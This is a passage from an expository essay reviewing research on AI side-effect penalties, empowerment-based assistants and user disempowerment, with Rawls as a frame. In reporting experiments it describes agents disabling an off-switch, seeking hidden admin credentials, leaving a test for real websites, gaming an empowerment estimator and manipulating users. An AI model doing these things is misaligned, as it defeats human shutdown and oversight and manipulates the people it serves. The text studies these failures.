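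A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room will break a vase in its path if that saves a step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) looks for a general penalty that would save designers from having to list every side effect to avoid. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that such damage matters because we may want the robot to do something else in the same place afterwards. The unknown next task plays the same role here as the botanists' report.

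The 2018 proposal subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state with which the designer compares the present one. The deviation measure d says how far the two differ, and β sets how much the difference counts. To define d, we first need the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

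N is the number of steps from x to y. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state the robot can reach with certainty in ten steps has a reachability of about 0.90. The robot's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the robot's best chance of ever reaching the state.

Earlier work penalised a robot for making the baseline itself hard to reach, so that d was 1 − R(current; baseline). This measure can't distinguish small damage from large. Once the robot does anything irreversible, the penalty is at its maximum, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. A robot that has to break an egg to make an omelette would incur no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. Relative reachability instead looks at every state:

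d = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

The formula sums, over all |S| states in the world model, how much harder each state is to reach now than it would have been from the baseline. Taking the maximum with zero discards any gains, so states that become easier to reach can't make up for the lost nursery. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment lacks this feature, because it can stay the same when one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable.

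For example, suppose a robot must move a box to reach its goal, and all ten states in its world model would have been reachable from the baseline. Pushing the box into a corner makes four of them unreachable for good, while pushing it aside makes only one unreachable. With γ = 1, the penalties are 0.4β and 0.1β. If pushing the box aside takes two more steps and the robot loses 1 point per step, it will choose that route when 0.3β is greater than 2, so β must be above about 7. But if reaching the goal earns 50 points, a β much above 500 would stop the robot from moving the box at all.

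Krakovna and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square tiles. Robots with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route and spared the box. Robots with the older penalty, or none, pushed it into the corner. For each penalty, the researchers had tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, according to a score that was hidden from the robot and already counted a cornered box as a failure. The test therefore shows that a suitable β exists, but a designer who doesn't know in advance which damage to look for would need another way to find it.

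### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalises the robot for changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. Once he has eaten it, no state that contains the dish is reachable. Robots that used relative reachability with this baseline therefore took the dish off the belt before it got to him. They preserved the option by preventing him from using it, which the researchers call interference.

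A second baseline, inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing from the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to stop him. But the baseline causes a problem if the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With discounting, even relative reachability penalises this deviation, because states with a broken vase now take longer to reach. The penalty recurs at every step while the vase is intact. The simulated robots took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break.

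Stepwise inaction avoids both problems in these tests. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the robot is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The comparison must also include later effects, because a vase dropped from a tower is still intact a moment later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures, one in which the robot acts and then does nothing further, and one in which it does nothing from that moment on.

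In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues described a case in which the stepwise inaction baseline fails. A robot leaves a house to go to a shop, and unless it shuts the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. Stepwise inaction penalises the robot for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it will shut it again. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase broken, so it gains nothing by going back to shut the door. Had the robot done nothing from the start, the vase would have stayed whole. Comparing the outcome with that baseline gives the robot a reason to shut the door, so Krakovna and colleagues recommend it.

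The same comparison also led the other robot to smash the vase it had rescued. In both cases the robot reverses an effect of its own earlier action, but we approve of shutting the door and object to breaking the vase, because somebody wanted the vase rescued. A baseline contains no information about what anybody wanted.

"Doing nothing" can be a poor default as well. If a car's driving system does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Stepwise inaction would then not penalise the system for spilling coffee over the seats, because the spill destroys no options that the crash would have left. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody has to specify it, and the 2020 paper leaves the choice of default policy to future work.

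The paper uses the default as a baseline to filter out bad outcomes that would have happened anyway, since these are not the robot's side effects. This is reasonable for a factory robot, but it also means that a household robot incurs no penalty for standing still while a person goes blind, even if the drops that would save her sight are in the next room. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that researchers in this literature use the baseline to measure and constrain an agent's impact, not to judge how well the agent performs.

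### Penalising gains as well as losses

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, approached the problem through designers' mistakes. A designer gives a factory robot the wrong reward, notices and corrects it. If the robot has already wrecked an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. They therefore wanted a robot that stays able to pursue other objectives, in the hope that this would keep it able to pursue the right one. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them:

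penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, so this formula has stepwise inaction as its baseline. A second formula turns the penalty into a share of what the robot could attain by doing nothing:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

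Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner would change those values to 4 and 7. The changes add up to a penalty of 6 + 1 = 7, or about 0.44 of the original total of 16. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the robot loses about 0.29 points for the push and gets 1 point for completing its task.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In the crate test, five random goals were enough to make the robot spare the crate, although nobody had specified that crates mattered. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others too. Conversely, an obstacle to one goal often obstructs others, as when spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

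Relative reachability penalizes a robot only for losing options, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes it for gaining them. The penalty on gains matters when a robot has an off-switch. A robot that disables its switch will be able to do more than one that people shut down, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. Turner and colleagues compared several versions of these penalties in five gridworlds. In the table, "yes" means that the robot behaved as its designers wanted.

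| Penalty | Spares the crate | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves the off-switch on | Doesn't put the rescued vase back | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction, gains and losses | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The same, but inaction from the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same, but starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
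| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Much of the difference between the two methods thus comes from the baseline and the treatment of gains. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and treated gains the same way. The successful version in the first row also had a perfect model of each action's consequences. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, failed the off-switch test.

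Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can discourage a robot from making improvements that people want. Most people would want a powerful machine to be slow to add to its own abilities, but few would want an assistant to be equally reluctant to add to the abilities of the people it serves.

### From gridworlds to language models

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Attainable utility preservation needs only an estimate for each auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this method by allowing other scoring functions in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts the weight λ while the system is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This addresses the difficulty of choosing λ in advance, but somebody must still decide which outcomes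 are undesirable.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model assistants when evaluating finished systems. One method replaces the assistant's real tools with simulated ones, so that risky actions do no harm. Another blocks the assistant's tool calls when the results would be hard to reverse.

Developers can also write the aim as instructions to the model. A specification of model behaviour reproduced in *SIGMA* (2026) tells the model to accept a worse expected outcome for lower variance, especially in unfamiliar situations ("If in doubt, don't"). It also forbids the model to commit the people it serves to recurring costs or long-term engagements without their explicit acknowledgement. This would rule out signing a two-year lease for a travelling owner who hasn't acknowledged the commitment. A written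 rule needs no list of states and can mention leases by name. But the model has to judge what counts as irreversible, and the rule doesn't specify how much usefulness to give up for caution.

### Whose options?

All the formulas so far measure what the robot can reach or attain. Heitzig and Potham object that such measures capture what an AI's actions foreclose for the AI itself, rather than what humans are able to do. Suppose a robot locks the medicine cabinet and keeps the key. The robot can still reach every state in which the cabinet is open, so relative reachability hardly changes, but the owner can no longer get her medicine.

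If the owner has to ask the robot for her medicine, she can get it only as long as the robot cooperates. What the robot can reach is therefore not a sufficient guide to what she can have, even if she acts only through the robot. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state can stay accessible entirely through other agents while the person's own actions lose their influence over whether it comes about. A measure of reachability would not register that loss.

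Heitzig and Potham describe their measure of goal-attainment capability as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, but it applies to the person rather than the robot.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, had already trained machines to consider another agent's options. Their helper watches a "leader" whose goal it doesn't know and tries to increase the number of states that the leader can reach. They argue that this should serve many different goals, and cite a theorem of Alexander Turner's on power-seeking in support. They propose three measures of the leader's choice:

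- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader may be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the uncertainty, in bits, about which of those states it will be.
- Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's next action.

Like effective empowerment, entropic choice gives little weight to exits that the leader seldom uses. It can also fail to distinguish control from chance, since buttons that produce random outcomes can score as high as buttons that work perfectly. Where nothing happens by chance, entropic choice equals the information that the leader's actions give about the future state.

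The state also includes the helper's position, so a formula that ignored this would reward the helper for moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the uncertainty that remains once the helper's actions are known.

The first test took place in a gridworld where a closed door stood between the leader and an apple, and only the helper could work the door's switch. When the helper looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps, it went to the switch and stayed there, and the leader got the apple. With a short horizon and little weight on later steps, the helper did nothing useful.

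In another test, the door was open and the apple lay in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead, but still valued later steps, stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. It blocked him from the one thing he wanted because going in to get it would have left him with fewer options. Franzmeyer and colleagues report this failure and found that a longer horizon fixed the problem in this test. But people often choose commitments that leave them with fewer options, and looking further ahead will not always show that more options will open up later.

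The results in two larger simulations were better. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple before either could eat. A helper that was told nothing about apples, and was rewarded only for how much immediate choice the leader had, did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and it was caught less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that a reward at every step is easier to learn from than a penalty that comes only when the leader is caught.

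The leader in all these tests was a program with fixed habits. In the two larger simulations, the researchers also calculated its immediate choice directly from its policy, which no assistant could do with a person. The method also has no baseline, so the helper can remove one of the leader's options if doing so adds two others. It measures choice from the person's standpoint, as Heitzig and Potham ask, but does not protect against particular losses as relative reachability does.

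### A society that decides late

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies something like the reasoning about the dam to humanity as a whole. He wants people first to reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe to a low level and keep it there. He then wants them to spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, a stage he calls the long reflection, before they commit to one.

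William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), supports the idea by pointing to past moral mistakes. Earlier generations accepted slavery and other practices that almost everybody now condemns, so our own values probably contain comparable errors. Making today's values permanent would make those errors permanent too. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make this possible, because machines that hold those values need not age or die. In more recent writing he uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is not itself ideal but is well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. People could work towards a viatopia without agreeing on what that future should be, much as Rawls's parties can choose primary goods without knowing their own ends.

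As before, the case for waiting depends on reflection teaching people something. Hanemann's point about learning also applies, because if societies learn about ways of life mainly by living them, one that tried nothing new would learn little. MacAskill therefore favours a world with a variety of cultures and political experiments. A society also needs a default while it decides, and the natural one is its existing arrangements.

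Those arrangements harm some people. A parliament that postponed the question of slavery in 1800 to reflect on it would have kept abolition possible but left people enslaved in the meantime. Patients who die while a society debates whether to permit a risky cure lose every option they had. In the dam example, waiting raises the average from 10 to 15, but the average doesn't show who gets what. If the villagers need electricity now and the drug would benefit people born later, waiting leaves the villagers without electricity to preserve an option that others will use.

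Rawls has his parties settle the basic liberties once and for all, rather than hold them open until more is known. The principles they choose then protect each person's freedom to change his or her mind. MacAskill recognises a similar need, which he calls a lock-in paradox. A society may have to lock in certain institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. A constitution that permanently guaranteed free speech and free movement would keep many futures open, but anyone who hoped to see the whole world live under one unchangeable religious law would lose that future.

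## Do assistants that aim at human control help people?

An assistant can raise a person's empowerment without helping with anything the person is trying to do. Most experiments testing whether raising empowerment usually helps have used a program in place of the person, but two studies recruited real users, 20 for a video game and 18 for a programming task.

### Clearing a path

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares an assistant that maximises empowerment with several that infer goals. A simulated person on a grid tries to reach a goal that the assistant cannot see, but he is trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant can move. In one arrangement two blocks trap him in a corner, and in another four blocks surround him in the middle of the grid. The researchers ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if he had not reached the goal after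 1,000 steps.

The empowerment assistant simulated 1,000 possible futures, counted the different final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. The goal-inferring assistants differed in which possible goals they considered. The averages in brackets exclude failed trials.

| Assistant | Success from the corner (average steps) | Success from the middle (average steps) |
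|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from every tile on the floor | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

With a short and correct list of goals, inference was just as reliable as empowerment and got the person to the goal sooner. With a long or mistaken list, inference often failed, always because the assistant pushed a block onto the goal and the person stopped beside it. Since he no longer moved, the assistant learned nothing more. A real person would have pointed at the block or complained, but the simulated person could not. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that moment would free him, and they suggest combining the two methods. Their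 results support empowerment more as a fallback when inference gets stuck than as a replacement for inference.

### Landing with a copilot

The same researchers then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a game most people find very hard, in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot received the player's commands and could override them. Its input included the player's last 20 commands but not the location of the flags.

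This copilot's main reward was for landing in the right place. The researchers added a small bonus for empowerment, which they approximated by the spread of positions that random commands would produce. They tried bonus sizes from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001. The comparison copilot was identical except that it had no bonus.

Each of the 20 participants practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first to cancel out the effect of practice. Players landed successfully in 17 percent of games with the ordinary copilot and in 33 percent with the bonus. (The paper prints the second figure with a minus sign, evidently a misprint.) The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

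It is less certain that the bonus copilot made players feel more in control. Asked whether they had enough control over the lander, they gave an average rating of 4.7 on a seven-point scale with the bonus copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Players' comments suggest that they gained one kind of control and lost some of another. The copilot kept the craft steady and slow but somewhat limited their use of the side thrusters, and most players could work with this.

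When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere and a landed one cannot. A smaller bonus helped because it was a minor part of a reward that already favoured landing. The study therefore shows that some concern for control can improve an assistant that has been given a task, but not that an assistant can do without a task.

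### More obstacles, and a shared kitchen

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues tested effective empowerment in harder versions of the block problem. With two blocks, their assistant took longer to learn than Du and colleagues' assistant but eventually did about as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. A version of Myers and colleagues' assistant that considered only the person's control at the present step did far worse than one that also considered later steps, with a discount factor of 0.9.

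They also used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and serve dishes. One cook was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and the other was the assistant. The scores are average rewards in three kitchens. "Reward inference" refers to an assistant that tried to work out what the first cook was rewarded for.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random action |
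|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment performed best in every kitchen. But reward inference did no better than random action in the first two kitchens and much worse in the cramped room, so its results are weak evidence of what a good goal-inferring assistant could do. Random action is the more informative comparison, and effective empowerment improved on it by about 21, 40 and 32 percent.

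In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, although another pot was nearly full. It followed the other cook's lead because this gave that cook's choice of pot more effect on what happened next. An assistant trained only to serve soup quickly might have finished the fuller pot instead.

### When does more control bring more reward?

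Myers and colleagues also offer a theorem that links effective empowerment to what people want. They imagine a person who might have any of a great many reward functions, each of which gives every state a number for how much the person wants it. The person follows a Boltzmann policy with rationality β. Let J be the reward that the person obtains, averaged over all these possible wants and measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be effective empowerment. Theorem 3.1 states that with a long enough look-ahead:

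√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Rearranging the formula shows that J is at least (e/β) × √E, where e is about 2.718. If β is 2, the average reward is at least about 0.27 when E is 0.04, and at least about 0.41 when E is 0.09. These figures use natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is about 0.69. An assistant that raises E therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward, but does not necessarily raise the reward itself.

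The theorem also assumes skill coverage and ergodicity. Skill coverage means that every way of dividing a fixed total reward among the possible states is equally likely, which amounts to deciding how much each state should count. Ergodicity means that the person can reach any state given unlimited time.

The proof has two main steps. First, the state far enough in the future does not depend on what the person does now, only on how the person generally behaves, which depends on what they want. So a present action can carry information about the distant future only by revealing the person's wants. Second, under the Boltzmann policy, someone with little at stake acts almost at random and reveals almost nothing, so if a person's actions reveal a lot, they must make a real difference to the reward. The guarantee shrinks as β grows because highly rational people reveal their preferences even when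 little is at stake.

The first step fails if a choice cannot be undone. Suppose the person in the two-lamp example can press a perfect button only once, and the chosen lamp then stays lit for good. If they are equally likely to want either lamp, their effective empowerment is 1 bit, or about 0.69 in natural units. With β = 1, the formula would then guarantee an average reward of about 2.3, even though the maximum is 1. Ergodicity must therefore mean that every state remains reachable whatever the person has done. That requirement rules out broken vases, flooded valleys and deaths, which are the cases that make preserving options worthwhile.

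Even where everything can be undone, a single action usually has less influence on states further in the future, so E may be small and the guarantee weak. The theorem also concerns an average over wants, so someone with unusual wants could lose while the average rises. It gives a reason to expect control and reward to go together in worlds where people can always start again, but much less reason elsewhere.

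### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start with useful code and then continue into a function the programmer did not want. The programmer accepts a long block, then spends time fixing the part based on a wrong guess.

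To train their assistant, the researchers cut finished programs at random points. At each cut, a language model that had not seen the programming problem estimated the probability of each remaining token (a word or part of a word). The researchers multiplied these probabilities and trained the assistant to write the continuation but stop before the product fell below a threshold. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 allows two tokens and a threshold of 0.0625 allows 26.

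The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about how a program will turn out, so a person typing it has little effective empowerment. If the assistant types it instead, the person sooner reaches a point where their next keystroke affects the outcome. But unpredictability only sets an upper limit on how much a keystroke can affect the outcome. Variable names, for example, are hard to predict but rarely matter. The method also never estimates what the programmer will be able to do afterwards, so it tests a rule of thumb derived from empowerment, not the measure itself.

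In a simulated test on 554 competition problems, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 28.2 percent of the problems when the assistant was trained for empowerment. They solved 17.0 percent when it was untrained and 9.7 percent when it was trained to write the next 20 tokens. The 192 percent gain reported in the abstract appears to come from the comparison with the 20-token assistant. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the gain over the best alternative was only about 10 percent. A language model also wrote the training programs, and the researchers did not check whether they were correct.

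In the trial with people, each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. The comparison assistant was an untrained model whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens.

| Result | Empowerment training | Untrained, 20-token limit |
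|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 had this preference. Ellis and colleagues report a probability of 0.015 that chance alone would produce this result, which corresponds to a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Participants also tended to find the suggestions more relevant, but chance could easily explain that difference.

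Participants may simply have preferred to be interrupted less. The empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions than its rival, and they were about half as long. A participant accepted roughly 17 of them, compared with 21 from the rival. An untrained model with a 10-token limit would have been a useful further comparison. In the simulations, where Llama-3.3-70B was the programmer, it accepted the untrained model's suggestions more often than the empowerment assistant's, but they led to fewer correct programs. The paper doesn't report how often the human participants solved their problems with each assistant, so we know which one they preferred but not which one made them better programmers.

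### Measuring the control that an AI has

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the empowerment of AI agents rather than of people. They asked whether an agent's effective empowerment indicates how capable it is. The agents were language models that act over many steps, for instance by browsing websites. The paper's estimator resembles the one Myers and colleagues used, but adds a stage that gives similar representations to different descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2".

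In three of four sets of web-browsing tasks, agents with more influence over what happened next generally earned more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no such relationship in the fourth set, online shopping. The agents there could already move around the site well, and Song and colleagues suspect that difficulty reasoning about prices limited their reward.

One model got a high empowerment score on tasks in a copy of Reddit because 40 percent of its attempts left the test for real websites. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the estimator counted this variety as influence. An assistant rewarded for its user's effective empowerment could exploit the same weakness by giving the user buttons that each produce a different useless result.

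The estimator may be more useful for alerting developers when an assistant gains access that its user may not have intended. The researchers hid the login details for a shop's administration pages and watched agents look for them. The estimator was not given any information that logging in was important, but its estimates averaged 0.27 bits when agents typed valid details and −0.09 when they typed invalid ones (the negative value is an estimation error, since true mutual information cannot be negative).

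### What users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an assistant leaves people in control just because they like it. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, and they used Claude models to classify the conversations.

Unlike all the measures so far, their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes rather than capacities. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs about it are false, his value judgments are not really his own, or his actions do not fit his values. If somebody who wants to save a forest asks an AI to write her comment to the planning authority, and the comment misstates her view, she is disempowered even though she could have written her own. A sailor who forgets how to navigate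 by the stars because he has satellite navigation has lost a skill, but he is not disempowered by this definition.

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the AI confirmed doubtful beliefs, or made moral judgments or personal decisions for the user. The most common severe kind was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" counted as close to "severe".

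Some people sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then regretted it and returned to tell the AI that the words had not been theirs. The researchers found signs of such actions in 0.018 percent of conversations. They regard such figures as a likely minimum, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the AI.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that immediate ratings may not reflect harm that appears later, or that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. If the second explanation is right, a user who hands over a decision might be getting what she wants, and an assistant that insisted on giving it back would be overruling her.

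The coding trial treated accepted suggestions as a sign of success, but in the conversations about relationships, accepting the AI's words unchanged was one of the warning signs. This is presumably because people care more about writing some things themselves. Most people would care who wrote their apology to a friend, while few programmers care who types a closing bracket. Counting accepted suggestions doesn't capture this difference, and neither does measuring how predictable the text is, because an apology may be quite predictable.

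Developers also make written commitments to users' control, as in the specification that forbids a model to sign people up for long engagements without their acknowledgement. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now generate some of their training data from such documents, citing publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, including one from 2026. But human ratings remain central to training. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A written commitment is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave until someone checks whether training rewards the promised behaviour.

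### Aims that nobody assigned

In both trials of empowerment with real users, the researchers chose the goal. Users had to land between two flags in one trial and pass a set of tests in the other. The goal stayed the same throughout, and success was easy to recognise. But the main argument for providing all-purpose means is that people's aims are often unclear and may change. A trial could test that argument directly by changing the programming problem halfway through and comparing how much of the earlier work remained useful with each assistant.

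Neither trial included an assistant that could ask the user questions. Ellis and colleagues avoid questions because they interrupt the user, but the interruption may be worth it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions and tested it with people, using 77 reference images. The results moved closer to the references than they did with the untrained model, and the advantage was clear when participants answered three to five questions. If so few answers are enough for many tasks, an assistant may seldom need to act without knowing what its user wants.

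The time spans were also short. Participants spent 15 minutes with each coding assistant, and the standard assistant that Myers and colleagues trained looked only about ten steps ahead on average. Someone who relies on an assistant for a year may gain time for harder work or lose the ability to work alone, but trials this short would show neither effect. The trials also recorded results only for the person being helped, although Yang and colleagues found in simulations that helping one person can take control away from another.

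## Do all-purpose means favour some ways of life over others?

Outside experiments, people choose their own aims, and all-purpose means are attractive because they seem fair to everybody, whatever they want. Rawls claimed this for primary goods, and his case for them rests on four advantages:

- People who disagree about the good can accept the same measure.
- Anyone can check how large a share each person has.
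- People remain responsible for their own ends.
- People can revise their ends without losing their claim to a share.

### Agreement and checking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citizens have no moral or religious authority that they all accept to settle their disputes, so Rawls wants principles that they can all endorse simply as citizens. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, can each see why the other needs an income, even though they will spend it differently.

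Empowerment looks even easier to agree on, because it contains no list of goods. It favours neither the Catholic nor the atheist, but it leaves out their shared view that some goals matter more than others. Both would put freedom of conscience far above the freedom to paint the front door green. Heitzig and Potham's individual power does need a list of goals, but it also leaves out this difference, because it counts every goal equally.

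Rawls also wants a measure that people can check. He warns that estimates of other people's happiness may reflect bias and self-interest, and he looks for objective grounds that everybody can recognise. Income appears on a payslip, and anyone can look up who has the right to vote. (The social bases of self-respect are harder to check, so his own list does not pass this test completely.)

The AI measures are much harder to check than income, which a person can count without spending. An assistant calculates a person's power using a world model, which it may have learned from data. If one system predicts that the two buttons in the earlier example work 90 percent of the time, and another predicts 60 percent, the first would calculate their owner's individual power as 0.70 bits and the second as −0.47 bits. She can test those predictions by pressing the buttons a hundred times. But if the systems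 disagree about whether she could have become a surgeon, she would have to live a different life to find out which was right.

Outsiders could still check part of the calculation. Developers could publish the formula, its settings and the list of goals, and an auditor could compare the system's predictions with what happened to people who pursued a given goal. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of their whole approach. They worry that developers could end up with "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and world models, particularly in the part of the model that predicts human behaviour. A firm that advertised how much power its assistant gave people would have a motive to choose an optimistic model.

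### Responsibility for one's ends

Rawls developed his argument about responsibility in a 1982 essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, published in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. An institution that aimed at equal satisfaction would have to give the second person more. Rawls thinks this would be wrong, because citizens help form their own tastes and can adjust them to the share they can expect.

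The AI measures share this advantage. None measures satisfaction, so none rewards an assistant for giving extra to people who are hard to please. But individual power depends on how people's lives have turned out so far. If two brothers start with the same savings and one gambles his away, he can then attain fewer goals than his brother. Heitzig and Potham's robot gives priority to people with less power, so it has a reason to make up the difference, and to do so again if he loses that money too.

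Rawls uses gambling to argue the opposite, that if the bets are fair and nobody cheats, the distribution of cash after the last bet is fair, whatever it is. He wants society to set up just rules and then let the results stand, without tracking every change in each person's position. He also prefers to spread the ownership of capital and skills widely at the start of each period, instead of redistributing income at the end. Heitzig and Potham's formula depends only on the state people are in, not on how they got there. That may be better for the gambler, but it treats him the same as a brother who lost the same amount to a thief, and most people would think the two have different claims to help.

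### Changing one's mind

The AI measures do best at leaving people free to revise their ends. If a monk loses his faith at fifty, his individual power does not change, because it never depended on which goal he was pursuing. An assistant that had spent thirty years learning what he wanted, however, would have to start again.

Scoring an assistant on individual power also avoids rewarding it for persuading people to want something easier, because the measure already covers every goal they might pursue. If developers instead score it on whether people get what they want, it can raise its score this way.

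However, Rawls's citizens need to be able to form and revise a conception of the good, which takes education, honest information and time to think. If an assistant used lies to talk the monk out of his faith, his individual power might not change. Effective empowerment creates a worse incentive. A person who always presses the left button has no effective empowerment, so an assistant that could influence her would raise its score by unsettling her until she pressed each button half the time, which would change her ends, but not through her own reasoning.

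### Do some means serve nearly every goal?

All four advantages depend on the premise that certain means help with nearly any aim. Rawls defended this premise by reflecting on how sensible people plan. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a similar claim mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and Franzmeyer and colleagues cited this theorem in support of their helper.

They represent an agent's aim by a reward function (a number for every state) and define power as the ability to do well under many different reward functions:

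POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent would collect from state s onwards if it always chose perfectly. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction converts the total into a reward per step. The average is over all the reward functions under consideration.

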